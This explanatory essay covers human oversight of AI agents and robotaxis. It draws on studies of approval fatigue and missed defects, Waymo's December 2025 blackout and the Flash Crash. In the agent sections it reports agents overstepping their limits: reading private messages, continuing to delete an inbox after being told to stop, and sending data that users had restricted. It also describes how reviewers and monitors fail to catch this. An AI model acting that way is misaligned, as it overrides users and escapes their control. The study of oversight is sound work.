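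*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

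*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. That is another reason to be careful about automating whatever people routinely approve.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Some of these were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent allowed, but 35 per cent also let the assistant read private messages.

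Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the prompts each person saw to about 11, from 18, yet people still approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that reached them, and 60 per cent of all overreaching actions went ahead. Having written some rules may have made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but it counts against the idea that people will read carefully if they get fewer prompts.

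### A plan is not a record

Developers who supervise coding agents also face more output than they can read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
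- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

One developer, however, approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on the developer to know how it worked. But an agent may change other things when it fixes one, so a careful reviewer has to reread the code after each fix.

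The shortcuts are reasonable but limited. A plan is quick to read and can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, but it can't show whether the agent followed the plan. Tests written by the agent can also miss errors, because the agent may have made the same wrong assumption in both the tests and the code.

Noticing a problem may not be enough either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes cases where an agent finished a consequential action before anyone could react. When people tried and failed to intervene with less autonomous systems, it was usually because the agent carried on, or made things worse, after the user objected (25 of 42 cases). Yan describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

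### How many errors do supervisors catch?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured this directly in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Each of their 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. A duty to keep supervisors aware of over-trust, like the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

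Few of the participants were idle. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
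| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people checked the code but not the part that could be wrong. Companies that measure oversight by counting clicks or comments would have missed this.

The 39 per cent figure is specific to these defects, since success ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. The pattern of confident misses is more likely to generalise.

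### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents will produce more such plans, which people will examine even less.

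Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for this position paper. They cite, among other evidence, the Polish colonoscopy study, the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The colonoscopy study is the most relevant because it measured professional performance. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they used to be more careful. The essay study concerns writing, which is very different from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct evidence that it has happened.

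Some findings fit their account less well. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and their success in fixing defects. If using agents quickly ruined judgement, heavy users should have done worse. However, with 36 people and no follow-up over time, the study could easily have missed a slow decline. Success did rise with programming skill, from 17 per cent of defects fixed by beginners to 39 per cent by intermediate programmers and 57 per cent by advanced ones. This suggests that people who lost programming skill would be worse at fixing defects, which supports part of what Mitchell and colleagues fear.

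Experience may also change how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, as long as the agent's mistakes are visible and reversible.

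### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Earlier warnings help drivers take over. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, *"Take Over!"* (2013), drivers received either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. With less notice, they reacted faster but drove worse. However, a car can give early notice only of problems it detects early.

In a *staged handover*, the car would alert the driver, keep driving while they look around, and hand over the steering only once they are ready. The main argument for this is that a driver takes three seconds to grab the wheel but may take 40 to steer well. A staged handover works for a planned motorway exit, but not for a sudden failure that leaves the car unable to steer while the driver gets ready.

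For AI agents, time is less of a constraint than information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers need to see. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks acceptable unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays:

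| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last display may be no better than the full log, because the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

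Clearer displays can also make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants judged 77 per cent of the agent's answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a negligible difference in such a small group. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one, perhaps because a row of green ticks reassured them.

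*Deliberate friction* makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for instance by having them record their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective versions, so staff would probably find ways around them unless a company reserved them for serious decisions.

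Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation for supervisors, but do not test them. Breaks make sense because concentration fades. Rotation has a drawback that Bainbridge's argument helps to explain, because each new supervisor arrives without knowing what has been happening. A handover period in which both supervisors watch would reduce that problem but would require extra staff.

*Regular manual practice* is the only one of these measures that addresses lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be too risky. The colonoscopy and pilot studies give reasons to do this, though neither shows how much practice is enough. If the pilots are typical, practice should focus on diagnosing faults. A company could have its reviewers do some cases without seeing the agent's answer.

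*Planted errors* may restore a supervisor's attention as well as test it. Airports already insert fake threats into images of passengers' bags. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint that alertness fades quickly. Participants' success rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first half of the study to 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although they may simply have become more used to the tasks.

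### When adding a person makes the result worse

All these remedies assume that adding a person improves the result. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Performance fell in decision tasks, such as classifying images, but rose in tasks that involved creating something. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

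This happens because a reviewer can overrule correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that reviewers perform like those with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues. They would stop about 15 unsafe requests and refuse about 139 harmless ones. Even ignoring the reviewers' time, the review is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does more than about nine times as much damage as a needless refusal. Leaking a customer's records easily meets that threshold, but sending a badly worded calendar invitation probably doesn't. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, however, and reviewers who rarely saw unsafe requests would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

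Software can sometimes do the checking instead. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from, and let it block actions without human review. In one agent's test runs, it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Such a monitor suits rules that a program can check, such as "summary totals only", but it would not help a user whose instructions were vague.

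Other recent results are more favourable to human supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 people working alone with the same people supervising recordings of a web agent, on sites designed to manipulate visitors. People did better when supervising on 10 of the 16 kinds of trick, the same on four and worse on two. But the researchers had picked the most cautious agent they could find, and people who watched it tended to look only at what it had selected. In an earlier test, the same agent had stopped to consult the user on five kinds of trick. It was right to ask, but people supervising it often failed to avoid those tricks. They did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25 and 82 per cent.

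People contribute most when they know something the machine does not. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist noticed only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' errors, while the agents found many of their own by reading code and logs. But the scientist often noticed problems that called for scientific judgement, including results that looked wrong when plotted, and so added much more than a second reader of the logs would have.

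## How many machines can one person rescue?

An alert and skilled operator can still be too busy to help. Companies want each person to look after as many machines as possible, and engineers call the number that one person can manage the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on a robot's *neglect time*, meaning how long it can work without attention:

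fan-out = neglect time / time per intervention + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 20 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. In the 20 minutes before the first car needs help again, the operator has time to help 40 others, so the fan-out is 41.

Waymo's staffing is close to this. In February 2026, it had about 70 operators on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The formula also works backwards. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood started with the number of robots a person can handle and worked out how much effort each robot requires. If Waymo's operators spend 30 seconds on each answer, each car can get an answer at most about once every 21 minutes on average. If they spend 10 seconds, the limit is once every 7 minutes. The true rate is probably lower, because operators must be idle some of the time.

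### Why averages mislead

The formula assumes that each request arrives just as the operator finishes the previous one. In practice, requests sometimes overlap, and at other times the operator has nothing to do. If requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average, standard queueing theory implies that cars will wait an average of 4.5 minutes for a single operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time.

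A shared pool makes waits much shorter because somebody is usually free. With 70 operators who are each busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is just over one second. Waymo's general pool is therefore sensible for an ordinary day.

But the pool works well only if the cars need help at different times. If a single event makes 1,500 cars each send one request, 70 people taking 30 seconds per request need almost 11 minutes to answer them all (1,500 × 30 / 70 seconds). The queue may not clear even then. If each car sends another request five minutes after it moves off, it will alternate between driving for five minutes and standing still for nearly six until the event ends.

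### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's operators faced a surge like this on the Saturday before Christmas 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for a reply.

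Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also covers the police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's text messages appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
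|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals failed. Waymo's cars had little trouble at first. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote operators rose far above normal. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a stalled Waymo car on the way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders and asked it to move the car. |
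| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called about another car, which was blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold. |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire crew. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service. City staff called again about the ambulance. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city received more reports of blocked streets than at any other time that day. |
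| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive texted that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report whether the delay harmed the patient. Another stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It thinks it missed many more because its staff were busy with the emergency.

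Waymo initially declined to tell regulators how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion.

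In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). But the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

### Too many questions at once

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. The requests had worked in minor outages, but this time they created a backlog. Waymo's cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

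The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The timeline supports his criticism. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after the surge began, and the city received the most reports after the suspension, so suspending service does not clear the streets immediately.

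William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without confirmation. The expected-cost rule for calling a person partly supports his argument, since a check that is worth a five-second wait may not be worth a ten-minute one. The software should therefore account for the length of the queue. But Waymo has not published how often an operator's answer stopped a car from making a mistake, which we would need to know to judge whether the cars could safely have skipped the checks.

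In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers a car at the back of the jam achieves nothing until somebody frees the car at the front. A company that treats each car as independent may therefore waste its operators' time just when it has too few of them. Smith was speculating about Waymo's system, but his point holds for any fleet whose operators answer requests in the order they arrive.

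Smith also questioned the cars' Level 4 label, which implies that they can stop safely without a person's help. A stationary car can still be unsafe, for example if it is blocking a fire engine. If a car simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 may be more accurate.

Waymo has since made several changes:

- An internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
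- Staff can mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests.
- A triage system sets priorities among operational problems.
- The people who answer the emergency hotline get more training.

The first two changes address the cause of the backlog. The second also means the cars will cross more dark junctions without human help, so Waymo needs to check how well they do it.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

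Senator Edward Markey began investigating remote assistance in February 2026, and his office published its findings on 31 March. The report comes from a politician who wants stricter rules rather than a safety agency, but the companies' written replies are public, so readers can compare them with his conclusions.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often operators help their cars. May Mobility replied that its rate changes quickly and that companies' figures are not comparable. Waymo called its figures trade secrets, but told Markey that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

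Waymo's reply may be accurate but omit the most important cases. According to its own filing, its cars wait at dark signals until an operator has dealt with the request. A company could resolve 95 per cent of requests without a person, and its cars could still block a city if the other 5 per cent came in the same hour. Regulators therefore need to know how many requests require an operator's answer, and how long the cars wait at the busiest times. Companies could give them these figures confidentially.

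The companies were more open about transmission delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US operators | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, operators in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
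| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's report treats these differences as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a car waiting at a junction. Waymo's figures also exclude the time it takes to assign a request to an operator and answer it, which is where the long delays in San Francisco arose.

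Transmission delay matters more for Tesla, which allows some remote driving but gave no figure for the delay. At Tesla's remote-driving limit of 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 2.2 metres in half a second.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators abroad. About half of its operators work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US road rules and that only its US staff deal with collisions and other complex events. The report's concern about licences seems better founded than its concern about distance, since an operator may have to recognise an unfamiliar sign or traffic rule. But the operator who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

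Markey also used the Austin incident to question all seven companies' assurances that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The San Francisco blackout exposed a different weakness, since being able to reject bad advice doesn't help a car that is still waiting for advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. That assurance is more useful, as long as the truck has somewhere to pull over.

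### Government action in 2026

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was drafting legislation (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). Another member of Congress had already asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's operators in the Philippines (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

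In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison called on companies to keep their cars from interfering with first responders. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the agency also plans performance tests for driverless cars and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Tests of a single car's driving would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, which was a shortage of operators that affected hundreds of cars at once.

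Simulated emergencies would be a better test. The law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author want regulators to make companies take part in them, according to Smart Cities Dive. San Francisco also asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test those plans. An exercise could have exposed the overloaded hotline without delaying a real ambulance.

Since July 2026, California has required companies to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute call, but it does not guarantee that the person who answers can move the car. A San Francisco fire chief told city supervisors that Waymo's remote operators sometimes cannot, so his crews have to move it themselves. Tesla says it allows low-speed remote driving so that it can recover stuck cars quickly. Waymo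 does not use remote drivers, which avoids some dangers but means more stuck cars have to wait for someone to reach them in person.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

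Although the order covers only California, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt in California in 2026. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order applies only to freeways, so Waymo can keep serving city streets in the meantime.

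### Stopping a whole network

When hundreds of machines need help at once, helping them one by one may be too slow. A company can instead send one instruction to the whole fleet, as Waymo did when it told its cars to pull over and park. Waymo then brought the cars back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic.

Stopping the cars works best early. At noon, most could still have reached a parking space, but by six o'clock many were stuck in traffic that they had helped to create. However, stopping early strands passengers and loses fares, and some alarms will be false. Waymo could have taken a smaller step first by refusing new trips in the blackout area and letting existing passengers finish their journeys.

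*Triage* means helping the most urgent cases first. Suppose 700 cars are waiting and one of them is blocking an ambulance. Seventy operators who spend 30 seconds on each car need five minutes to help them all, so the ambulance could wait that long if cars are helped in order of arrival. Triage sends the blocking car to the next free operator, but only if the software can identify that car.

San Francisco already sends companies messages asking them to keep their cars away from emergency scenes, and it sent two about the building fire that evening. City officials later suggested sending these messages directly to Waymo's software. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative would not commit to this. A direct connection would need safeguards against false messages, but nobody would have to answer a phone.

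### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets have more experience of stopping many machines at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on it that September. They concentrated on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index:

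1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
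3. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price fell by more than 5 per cent.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the fund's program was still selling.

Each program followed its own rules, but together they formed a loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the fund's program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the high-speed programs then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the fund's program would try to sell 1,800, even though there were no more real buyers than before. The pause interrupted the loop and gave other traders time to place orders.

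Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate the cause, but the pause worked because the exchange had decided in advance when its software should stop trading. A robotaxi company could similarly refuse new trips in an area automatically once the average wait for an operator passes, say, one minute. Waymo's new alert is a step in this direction, but staff still have to decide how to respond.

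The comparison has limits. A halted market leaves traders unable to sell, but a halted car may block a street. The five-second pause also covered only the futures contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in individual securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, but these can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, a sharp price fall triggered nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to value funds that held the halted shares. Pausing machines individually may therefore disrupt others that depend on them, much as a stalled robotaxi traps those behind it.

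Blame for the Flash Crash remains disputed. The regulators' 2010 report emphasised the fund's selling program and did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London. In 2015, US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. Economists disagree about how much difference he made, but the exchange was able to stop the fall without having to settle that question.

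### Who is at fault when help comes too late?

The remote operators are the least plausible candidates for blame in San Francisco. They did not decide how many people to employ or when to suspend service. An operator who answered one request every 30 seconds was doing the job properly, even if hundreds of cars were waiting. A wrong answer under that pressure would also be more excusable than one on a quiet day.

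The utility, PG&E, helped cause the blackout, but Waymo designed cars that wait for a person at dark signals. Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and Waymo had specific warnings. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called its hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company that time too.

In Waymo's defence, no company can reasonably employ enough people for the worst hour of the year. To answer 829 requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each, Waymo would need about 415 operators on duty, six times as many as it reported two months later, and most of them would usually have nothing to do.

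But Waymo had cheaper options. It could have planned to suspend service sooner and prepared the blackout setting that it introduced afterwards. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and will make fewer robotaxis available or bring in more staff when necessary. Reducing the number of cars costs much less than keeping hundreds of operators in reserve. Waymo was therefore at fault mainly for lacking a good plan for overload, and less for how many people it had on duty.

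At the March hearing, Waymo's representative said the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps". That is more than many companies offer, but the statement applies more clearly to the unanswered calls than to the decision to keep the service running. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The city cannot judge whether the company has dealt with the problem without that information.

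If the delay had injured the patient in the ambulance, Waymo's promise of help might also have mattered in court. Under American law, a company can be liable for carelessly providing a service it undertook for others' safety, particularly if people relied on it, as San Francisco's dispatchers relied on the hotline. The patient would still have to prove that a faster answer would have got the car out of the way in time.

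Regulators share some responsibility if they let a fleet grow without checking how its operators would cope with a surge in vehicles needing help. Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco officials had reported dozens of robotaxis coming to a standstill. The state therefore had reason to ask what would happen if many cars stopped at once, but Waymo was in a much better position to find out because it knew its own staffing and software.
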